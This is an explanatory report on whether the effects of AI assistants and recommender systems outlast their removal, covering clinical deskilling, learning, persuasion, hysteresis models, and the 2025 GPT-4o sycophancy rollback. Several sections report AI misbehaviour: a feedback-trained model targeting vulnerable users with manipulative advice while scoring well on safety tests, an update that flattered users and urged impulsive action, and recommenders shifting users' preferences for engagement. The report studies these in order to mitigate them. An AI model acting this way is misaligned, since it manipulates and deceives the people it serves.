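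The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In fact, the second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas. Among the five women doctors, the rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, but among the 14 men it dropped by only 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Rates also fell furthest at the centers where they had started highest, which could be partly a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

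In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues said it was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. A Norwegian trial has since come closer to a proper test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

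| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterward looks higher than at the start, but some of the doctors with low rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. In an analysis that accounts for differences between the doctors, almost none of the gain remained. So these doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to learn.

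For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, a drop of up to about 5 points is within the margin of error. The Polish study's interval starts at a drop of 1.6 points, so both studies are consistent with a modest loss. The Norwegian trial makes a loss of 6 points or more unlikely, at least among these six doctors. It may also have been less likely to detect a loss, because the AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate. If they paid little attention to the AI, removing it would have had little effect. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it could have missed a loss among the inexperienced doctors if ordinary practice was improving their skills at the same time.

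A third study supports the same conclusion as the Norwegian one. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study followed 53 doctors for three years while they did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. In the procedures without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving, and those with low rates showed no significant change. On balance, the evidence for lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak, and a large loss seems unlikely to be widespread.

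All three systems were designed to help doctors find growths, not to keep doctors dependent. Their design is still relevant to the effect, because a detector that marks every suspicious area saves the doctor from searching, and the more reliable it is, the less reason the doctor has to search.

### Students who practiced with a chatbot

Experienced doctors can lose a skill they already have, while students may never acquire it because the assistant does the work that would have taught them. Students who take an exam without the assistant can struggle much as those doctors do, but they have no old skill to recover and still have to do the learning they missed.

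Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with high school math students, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. They then took an exam without help. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse on the exam than those who had practiced without AI. The hint-giving version largely prevented this loss. *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that students come to rely on easy access to information.

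The two chatbots used the same underlying model and differed only in policy, so changing the policy before students practiced changed the effects that remained afterward. The experiment did not test whether the hint-giving version could undo the harm to students who had already practiced with the ordinary one.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a more positive result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, then took a test without AI and another a week later. The students who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though their lead was smaller on the second. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up.

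Within this average, the gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, a difference like the one between Bastani's two chatbots. If students chose how to use the AI, this difference is weaker evidence than the overall result, because those who used it as a tutor may have been more interested in the topic to begin with. The task also matters, since a student reading up on a new subject can learn from an AI's answer, whereas much of the value of a math exercise is in working it out.

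These experiments lasted hours or days. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) is a large study that uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where both researchers work. It compares math word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph, which they cannot easily paste. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve the word problems fell by 2.8 percent a quarter, or 27 percent over eleven quarters. The drop was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

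Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students spent less time and also learned less. The comparison with graph problems helps rule out causes that would affect all math, such as the aftermath of the pandemic, but it cannot show which students used AI. None of the students lost access to AI, so the study examines how years of access affect learning, not whether the effect reverses.

Companies tune general chatbots partly toward answers that users like, and a student with a deadline may like a finished answer better than a hint. An assistant tuned for approval could therefore teach less than one tuned for learning. None of these studies varied the tuning of the model itself, so they did not test this possibility.

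### How long a chatbot's persuasion lasts

In the persuasion studies, the researchers told the model to change people's minds. These are the only assistants in this group whose goal matches the measured effect. But in the two main studies, the effects the researchers followed up came from models instructed in writing to persuade, not from models trained on how far people's opinions moved.

The longest-lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue them out of it with facts, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale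 from 0 to 100.

The team asked the same people again after 10 days and after two months, and belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was practically zero, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points either way, so nearly all of the effect remained. About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

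These figures come from the original paper, which has since been corrected. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data for 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The updated summary still reports a reduction of about 20 percent lasting two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The immediate effect is therefore well supported. The two-month figure is less certain because only the first of the original experiments had follow-ups.

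Political opinions seem to drift back sooner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes to AI models instructed to persuade them of a position on a political issue. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. GPT-4o was only instructed to persuade in these conversations, not trained to, though the researchers also trained models to be more persuasive elsewhere in the study. If the effect was fading exponentially toward zero, which one follow-up cannot confirm, its half-life would be about three weeks, and around 15 percent of it would remain after two months.

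A newer set of experiments found that less of the effect lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and contacted participants again in September 2026. By then, 14 percent of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, at least as large a share as for the humans. One of the experiments compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers for the charity Save the Children. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the fundraisers' had a detectable effect.

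| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Attitudes | Follow-up in September 2026 | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Charity donation | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

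Before releasing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI also ran a test with over 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races. A week later, the effect of AI conversations on which party people said they preferred was 0.8 percent, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI reports the immediate effect only as 65 percent of the effect of conversations with humans, so the share that remained is unknown.

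The subject of the conversation probably explains part of the spread. A conspiracy theory depends on factual claims, and the AI in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment answered the particular claims each person had made. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has a reason to stay unconvinced when it comes up again. Opinions on a current political issue also depend on the news, which brings new arguments from both sides every month. The same reasoning applied to the Fox News viewers who watched CNN, whose knowledge seemed likely to outlast their opinions. The studies also differ in models, countries and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test in which the same AI argues about a factual claim and a political issue, with the same follow-up for both.

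All of these effects come from one or two short conversations, but many people talk to an assistant daily. Suppose someone had one persuasive conversation a week on the same issue, and each had the same immediate effect, which then halved every three weeks. If the effects added up, the total would level off at almost five times the effect of a single conversation, and half of it would be gone three weeks after the conversations stopped. In practice, the tenth conversation would probably persuade less than the first.

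### Replacing the assistant instead of removing it

When a company corrects an assistant, it usually replaces it with a new version rather than removing it. All the studies of errors and skills measured people working without an assistant, so their results could overstate or understate how much of the effect would last after a replacement.

The closest thing to a test concerns beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Later corrections reversed the effect of the AI that had argued for the theory. This suggests that new information can undo a false belief people got from an assistant, at least when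 it addresses that belief directly. An improved assistant that never raises the subject might leave the belief in place.

In the same experiments, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced the AI's ability to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. These safeguards protect people in future conversations, but someone who has already had the misleading conversation still needs the correction.

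Replacing a biased AI with an accurate one might correct the errors people inherited from it better than removing the AI would, or it might only hide them. If Vicente and Matute's participants had switched to an accurate AI, their answers would probably have improved at once, because they tended to follow the AI's labels. They might also have relearned the right rule from correct labels on the key images, or they might have kept following the labels without learning anything. Researchers could find out by adding a middle phase in which some people use the accurate AI and others work alone, then testing everyone without AI. Neither of Vicente and Matute's papers includes such a phase.

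The danger with skills is that a better assistant hides their loss until the assistant fails. A doctor whose own detection rate has dropped can still do well with a good detector. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation and argue that it need not be harmful, since doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on examining hidden areas or deciding how to treat what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record results with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

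The Polish centers were already doing something close to the second part. After adopting the AI, they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382). If Budzyń and colleagues are right that the doctors' own detection rate fell because of the AI, frequent work without it did not prevent the fall.

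## Simulations in which undoing the policy does not undo the effect

No experiment has put people on an algorithmic feed for years, taken it away and then followed them for years more. Researchers can simulate this in seconds, but the simulated people are equations, and whether they return to their old state depends on what the programmer assumed about them. Simulations can therefore show which assumptions make an effect permanent, and so what to look for in real people, but they can't show that real effects persist.

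### A preference that returns to its baseline

Let p be the share of political videos that a simulated user would like in their feed, s the share the feed shows, and b the user's baseline, the share they drift back to when nothing pushes them. Each week the preference moves a little toward both:

p₍t+1₎ = p₍t₎ + a(s − p₍t₎) + d(b − p₍t₎)

Suppose the baseline is 20 percent, the feed shows 80 percent, and a and d are both 0.1. After 20 weeks the company removes the policy, which sets a to zero and leaves only the pull toward the baseline.

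| | Start | 10 weeks on | 20 weeks on | 10 weeks off | 20 weeks off | 40 weeks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred share | 20% | 47% | 50% | 30% | 24% | 20% |

The effect reverses completely, though slowly. On the way up, the gap to the new level halves about every three weeks. On the way down, it takes more than six weeks to halve, because only one of the two pulls is still working. (These rates are invented. The after-effect in the phone experiment halved in about five weeks.)

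The reversal depends on a pull back toward a fixed baseline. If d is zero from the start, the preference climbs to 73 percent over the 20 weeks and stays there, because nothing pulls the user back. If the baseline itself moves toward the user's current preference, the two meet somewhere in between, and part of the effect is permanent.

Peer influence can also keep simulated people from returning to their baseline opinion. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), a simulated person with no peer influence gradually forgets a topic and returns to a neutral opinion. But when the same simulated people influence one another through a fixed network, they settle on a shared opinion that isn't neutral.

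### A group with two stable states

Now let x be the share of a large simulated group that is hostile to the other political party. Every week, the feed makes a fraction q of the group hostile, whatever they thought before. Everyone else looks at three randomly chosen members and copies the majority. The chance that at least two of the three are hostile is 3x² − 2x³, so:

x₍t+1₎ = q + (1 − q)(3x₍t₎² − 2x₍t₎³)

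Without the feed, q is zero. Hostility then dies out if less than half of the group is hostile, and spreads to everyone if more than half is. Half is the *tipping point*. Here are three runs that start with no hostility:

| Policy | At removal | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 6 weeks later | 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 for a year | 17% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| q = 0.2 for 4 weeks | 43% | 35% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
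| q = 0.2 for 5 weeks | 52% | 54% | 60% | 71% | 100% |

The effect of the weak push is fully reversible even after a year. A push of less than one-ninth never takes this group past the tipping point, however long it lasts. With the stronger push, one extra week determines whether the effect disappears or keeps growing after the push ends. This failure to return when the cause is reversed is called *hysteresis*. To bring the hostile group back, the company would have to push people the other way, by more than one-ninth and for long enough.

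In the 2020 experiments on Facebook, friends who still had the old feed may have sustained participants' hostility. But in a group that had already passed a tipping point, hostility would persist even if the company switched off that feed for everyone.

### Polarization that outlasts its cause

The best-known simulation of this kind, from *Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021), models a legislature with two parties of 50 members rather than a feed. Members never change party. Each has a position from −1 to +1 on each of ten issues, and at first these positions are near the middle and unrelated to party. At each step, a random member meets another and moves either toward or away from the other's positions.

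Which way the member moves depends on the distance between the two:

D = β × party distance + (1 − β) × issue distance

Both distances run from 0 to 1, and β is the importance of party. The chance of moving closer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α)))), where α is intolerance. When α is 0.3, for example, members usually move toward anyone at a distance below 0.7 and away from anyone beyond it.

Macy and colleagues slowly raised β until the parties split into opposing camps, then lowered it again. With α at 0.1, the camps came back together only after β had fallen far below the level at which they had split. With α at 0.3, they never came back together, even at β = 0, when party no longer counted. Raising and lowering intolerance instead of β produced similar hysteresis loops.

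At the start, two typical members are about 0.18 apart, so with α = 0.3 and β = 0, the formula gives a chance of over 99 percent that one moves toward the other. After the split, members of opposite parties disagree on almost everything and are nearly 1 apart, which reduces the chance to about 5 percent. Party identity was needed to line up members' positions across issues, but once they are lined up, disagreement on the issues is enough to keep the parties apart.

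The team also tested whether a shared threat, such as a pandemic, could reunite the parties. They added it as an eleventh issue on which everyone agreed at first. The threat nearly always reunited the parties if it was important enough. When it was moderately important, two runs with identical settings could end in opposite ways.

The result depends heavily on repulsion, the assumption that people move away from those they disagree with. With α at zero, all influence brings members closer together. The evidence for repulsion in real people is mixed, and some media experiments suggest the opposite. Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side became slightly less polarized, and Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN became more critical of Republican politicians. But following an opponent's news may differ from arguing with an opponent, and the simulation models colleagues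 who deal with each other directly.

Macy and colleagues see signs of their model in recent American events, such as mask wearing becoming partisan during the pandemic. That fits a country too divided to unite against a threat, but it doesn't test hysteresis, because such a test requires the original cause to weaken. A related model in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* closely reproduces the polarization of each US Congress over 60 years, but polarization grew in recent decades, so voting records also offer little chance to observe a reversal.

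Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) model the effect of technology more directly in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*. Each of their 200 simulated people had one of four identities and eight connections, at first all with neighbors, regardless of identity. The team then replaced the neighbors one by one with distant people who shared the person's identity, as the internet makes possible, and afterward reversed the process. Identities grew strong as distant connections replaced local ones. During the reversal, most identities weakened late, and the strongest stayed strong even when every connection was local again.

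The model's feedback rule explains this. Meeting someone with the same identity strengthens a person's own, and meeting someone with a different one weakens it, by an amount proportional to the product of their strengths. Suppose two of a person's eight neighbors share their identity. When all identities are at the minimum strength of 0.05, the six others outweigh the two, and the total is slightly negative (−0.01). If one identity has reached the maximum of 0.95 while the rest are still weak, the total for someone with that identity is +1.5, so the same mix of neighbors that weakened the identity before the technology arrived now strengthens it.

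The hysteresis began to break down when Törnberg and colleagues cut the rate of random place-swapping between people from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. That rate is hard to match to anything in real life, so the simulation is better evidence that such a trap is possible than that any society is in one.

### Recommenders that change the users they learn from

Neither of those simulations includes software that adapts to people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how such software can change its users. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away users who are harder to predict. Developers usually intend only the first, but all three can raise the score.

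In a simulated news service, showing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less. Researchers compared ordinary training with a method that trains 20 recommenders side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made simulated users' interests change faster and further, even though the recommenders were scored the same way. Moving recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, worked as a remedy in simpler tests but not in the news service.

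A recommender can also change its users without gaining anything from it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a contextual bandit that wrongly assumes fixed tastes while its simulated users drift toward whatever it recommends. The paper approximates their random interaction with equations for its average behavior and uses these to work out the long-run outcome. Under some conditions the bandit still learns what its users like, but the more it repeats what has worked instead of experimenting, the more it can polarize them.

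Restoring the exact old policy may not help either. In *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), simulated people largely ignore recommendations far from their own opinion. If everyone holds opinion x and the system recommends u, the group is drawn toward:

u × e^(−4(u − x)²)

Grünter and colleagues show that a second stable state appears once u exceeds 0.7835. Suppose the group starts at 0 and the system recommends 0.9. By this formula, the group's opinion settles at about 0.05, because 0.9 is too extreme to have much influence. If the company switches to 0.7, the group moves to 0.7. If the company then restores the original 0.9, the group is close enough to follow and settles at 0.9 instead of returning to 0.05.

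Users have little control in these models. But *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) lets simulated users decide whether to consume what the platform recommends, and finds that they can avoid being drawn toward the platform's position.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

If some shifts are hard to undo, it would be better to predict them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this:

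1. Collect records of the lists that past policies showed users and what users chose from them.
2. Train a model to predict each user's next choice. The model first has to estimate the user's current preferences, and an assumed rule then turns these into a choice.
3. Give the model lists from a policy nobody has used yet. It predicts a choice, adds that to the user's history, estimates the new preferences, and so on. The result is a forecast of how preferences would change.
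4. Compare the forecast with changes that seem safe. One comparison is no change at all. The other is "natural" change, which the team defines as what would happen if the user saw random recommendations.
5. Train the new policy to score well by all three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed naturally.

To test this, the team needed to know users' true preferences, so they simulated the users. They also deliberately built in an incentive for manipulation. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

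| Average total score per simulated user | Trained for the next choice | Trained for long-run engagement | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The policy trained for long-run engagement produced the most engagement, by giving people things they would not originally have valued. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though it would matter to a company.

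These policies trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on the forecasting model, and the penalized policy did almost as well when trained that way. The forecasts correctly ranked the penalized policy above the unpenalized one, but they understated the unpenalized policy's harm, putting its total score at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3.

The tests measured shifts only while a policy was running. The same method could forecast the effects of a rollback by giving the model the new policy's lists followed by the old policy's. For that forecast to be reliable, the records would probably have to include users who had been through a similar reversal.

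### Whether any baseline is neutral

The penalty needs a standard for what people would have wanted without the system, and no candidate is neutral. Using people's starting preferences penalizes all change, including change for good reasons. In the table, people's choices under the penalized policy fit their starting preferences better than their current ones, so the policy may have been holding them to their starting preferences. Krueger and colleagues had warned that removing a recommender's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same.

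Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they reflect whatever creators have uploaded. If half of the videos are about celebrities, "natural" change comes partly from being shown many celebrity videos. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the engagement policies.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that the choice is partly a moral one. They propose limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences compared with a baseline policy. The baseline could differ by setting, and for a teaching program it might be a human tutor. They add that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A later proposal by Carroll and others would approve only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences a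 person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often mean doing nothing.

When a new policy is meant to correct a system already in use, "starting preferences" are the ones people have on the day the new policy begins. If an earlier policy shifted those preferences over years, a penalty on further change would preserve that shift.

### Language models trained on user feedback

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how researchers extended this work from recommenders to AI systems in general. With language models, some of what is hard to undo may be in the model itself.

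Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users asked for support for harmful habits and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving the rest proper advice. Adding safety examples throughout training reduced the harmful behavior only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

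The simulated users in that experiment didn't adopt the model's views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when people learn from a model that is also learning from them. In their equations, each simulated person combines their own observations with the AI's opinion, without realizing that the AI's opinion already includes theirs. They count their own evidence twice, the AI learns from the result, and the error goes around again. With N − 1 people, the group becomes confident of something false if:

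(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold if both values exceed 0.1. Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially while new observations accumulate at a steady rate, so the observations can't outweigh the echo.

Qiu and colleagues call this lock-in irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only as long as people trust the AI. If people stopped listening to it, each would immediately return to their own observations, which the model stores separately and which are correct on average. Real people may not be able to separate what they saw from what an assistant told them, and if they can't, the false belief could persist.

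The team also analyzed real users' conversations in a dataset called WildChat. The range of ideas in users' messages dropped after new versions of GPT came out, and the drops lasted. That fits the feedback loop, but in some cases the range grew over time, and no one withdrew a version to see whether the earlier range returned.

An effect can also persist in the ratings used for training. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that people rate answers the model itself wrote. If the model's better answers also mention AI a lot, raters will prefer them for their quality, but the ratings don't record the reason, so training reinforces both the quality and the habit of mentioning AI. A company that restored an earlier model but kept those ratings could train the same habit into it again.

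## Two corrections of systems in use: the GPT-4o rollback and Australia's plan for feeds

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after a new version turned out to flatter people. A *rollback* like this, which replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, can reach every user within about a day. Australia is changing social media feeds much more slowly. In November 2026, its Parliament passed a law meant to let people choose a default feed without recommended posts, but platforms don't have to offer one yet.

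### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company realized something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

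Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines *sycophancy* as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. GPT-4o learned it in training, in which several *reward signals* score the model's answers and the higher-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

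A small calculation with invented scores shows how that can happen. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher overall as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal by the same margin.

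OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of the positive results. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied heavily on users' approval, which the model had been trained to win.

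### What the rollback left in place

The rollback restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which earlier updates had already shaped. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback removed what the last update had added but left in place any flattery that came from earlier ones.

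Some effects were outside the model. If someone quit a job that Saturday because ChatGPT had encouraged it, the rollback did not restore the job. ChatGPT can also carry information from one conversation into later ones, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post mentions removing memories saved during those days. Thumbs-up ratings of flattering answers could also affect later training, though OpenAI said it was changing its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

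Neither post reports any measurement of users' beliefs or habits after the rollback. Most of the remedies they describe, such as tests for sycophancy and a rule that bad behavior can block a launch, are meant to catch future bad updates before release.

OpenAI could have used its A/B test to look for effects that persisted after the rollback. Users in the test group had the new version before everyone else, and from April 29 they and the comparison group were back on the same model. Google's advertising team had to set up such a post-period deliberately. If OpenAI assigned the groups at random, any remaining difference in how often people asked for personal advice, or how readily they accepted the first answer, would have been an after-effect of the extra exposure. OpenAI would have needed a survey to measure effects on beliefs.

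The effect on most people was probably small, because they had the update for less than a week, but it could have lasted. In the British experiment on political persuasion, more than a third of the effect of a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A flattering model mostly agrees with what people already think, so they may encounter less in daily life that would reverse the change in their beliefs.

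### When users resist the correction

The rollback removed a version of GPT-4o that people had used for days. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the whole model, which people had used in various versions for 15 months, with GPT-5. Many users protested. Some felt they had lost a companion, and others said GPT-5 did their work less well. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

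The old policy persisted here because people who had become attached to it pressed the company to keep it running. This differs from the persistence of a habit, or of a follow list, which stays the same because people leave it alone. An assistant trained partly on approval is likely to attract this kind of support, and a company that depends on subscriptions has reason to listen. The delay then gives the remaining users another half-year to become more attached.

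OpenAI had some warning. In May 2025 it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It was already studying emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its pre-release checks.

The opposing view is that users were defending a product they had good reason to value. GPT-5 was a new model with its own strengths and weaknesses, so opposing the switch was not the same as opposing a reduction in flattery. A novelist who has spent a year learning how to get useful criticism from one model loses that ability when the model is withdrawn. The events of April also support this view, because users complained about the sycophantic version, which people who only wanted flattery would have had no reason to do. OpenAI relied partly on their feedback when it decided to withdraw that version, and thanked those who had spoken up.

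The protest alone can't show how much of the attachment was of each kind. A blind comparison of the two models' answers would help test the novelist's case, but people might still favor flattery, as they did in the A/B test. Researchers could learn more by asking people to name a price for another month of GPT-4o, randomly taking it away from half of them for a month, and then asking again. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people wanted less money to stay off the platform after they had spent four weeks away. A similar fall here would suggest that part of the attachment had been habit, or a misjudgment of what life without the model would be like. If the price didn't fall, the novelist would have a strong case.

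OpenAI's first post on the rollback proposed letting people choose among several default personalities, since no single default suits everyone. That would probably reduce protests, but it would also let the people who most want the agreeable personality keep it, and they may be the ones it affects most. Australia's law has the same weakness, because the people most affected by their feeds may be the ones who choose to keep them.

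### What Australia's Parliament passed

The Australian government published its draft law on September 8, 2026. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes the feed plan, which would require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 could choose a feed that includes personally recommended posts or one that shows only posts from the friends and creators they follow. (Australia already has a minimum age for social media.) The plan is part of a wider Digital Duty of Care, which also covers games, apps and AI chatbots.

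Public consultation on the draft ended on September 22, according to the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill allowing users to switch off social media* (2026) reports that the government had introduced the bill by mid-October. The governing Labor Party lacked a Senate majority and needed the Greens' support, and the Greens won changes in return. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) says these included a right for people to sue technology companies for harm, and fines for platforms that fail to protect users from addictive algorithms.

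The bill passed on November 25 by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The plan has a legal basis but is not yet in operation. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the wider duty has a 12-month transition. For feeds, the law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 elections.

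The plan determines which accounts supply the posts but not the order in which they appear, so it does less than the switch to chronological feeds that people often describe. A platform might still be able to put the most provoking posts from followed accounts at the top. The new part is that a person chooses once and the app must keep that setting. X already had a "Following" tab in 2023, but an app can offer such a tab and still open on recommendations every time.

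The September statement doesn't specify which feed people get if they ignore the notification, and that default could matter more than any other detail. Only about a quarter of the X users in the 2023 experiment had switched away from the default feed. Most experts would have preferred to make people opt in to recommendations, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*.

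### Supporters, platforms and researchers

The campaign group Teach Us Consent had asked for that stronger version, with recommendations off unless a person turns them on. Its founder, Chanel Contos, argues in Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) that the choice gives people back the autonomy large technology companies took from them. The group is now campaigning for a similar law in the UK.

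Platforms reply that people say they want chronological feeds but use them less, as *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports. The claim that people use them less is well supported, since time on Facebook fell by about a fifth in the 2020 experiment. This doesn't necessarily count against the plan. People may use the app less because the feed is worse, or because it no longer keeps them there longer than they meant to stay. *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has also opposed parts of the plan.

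The US ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and Taylor called the law an attack on free speech. These objections concern the duty to prevent harm. They apply much less to the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets anyone who wants recommendations keep them.

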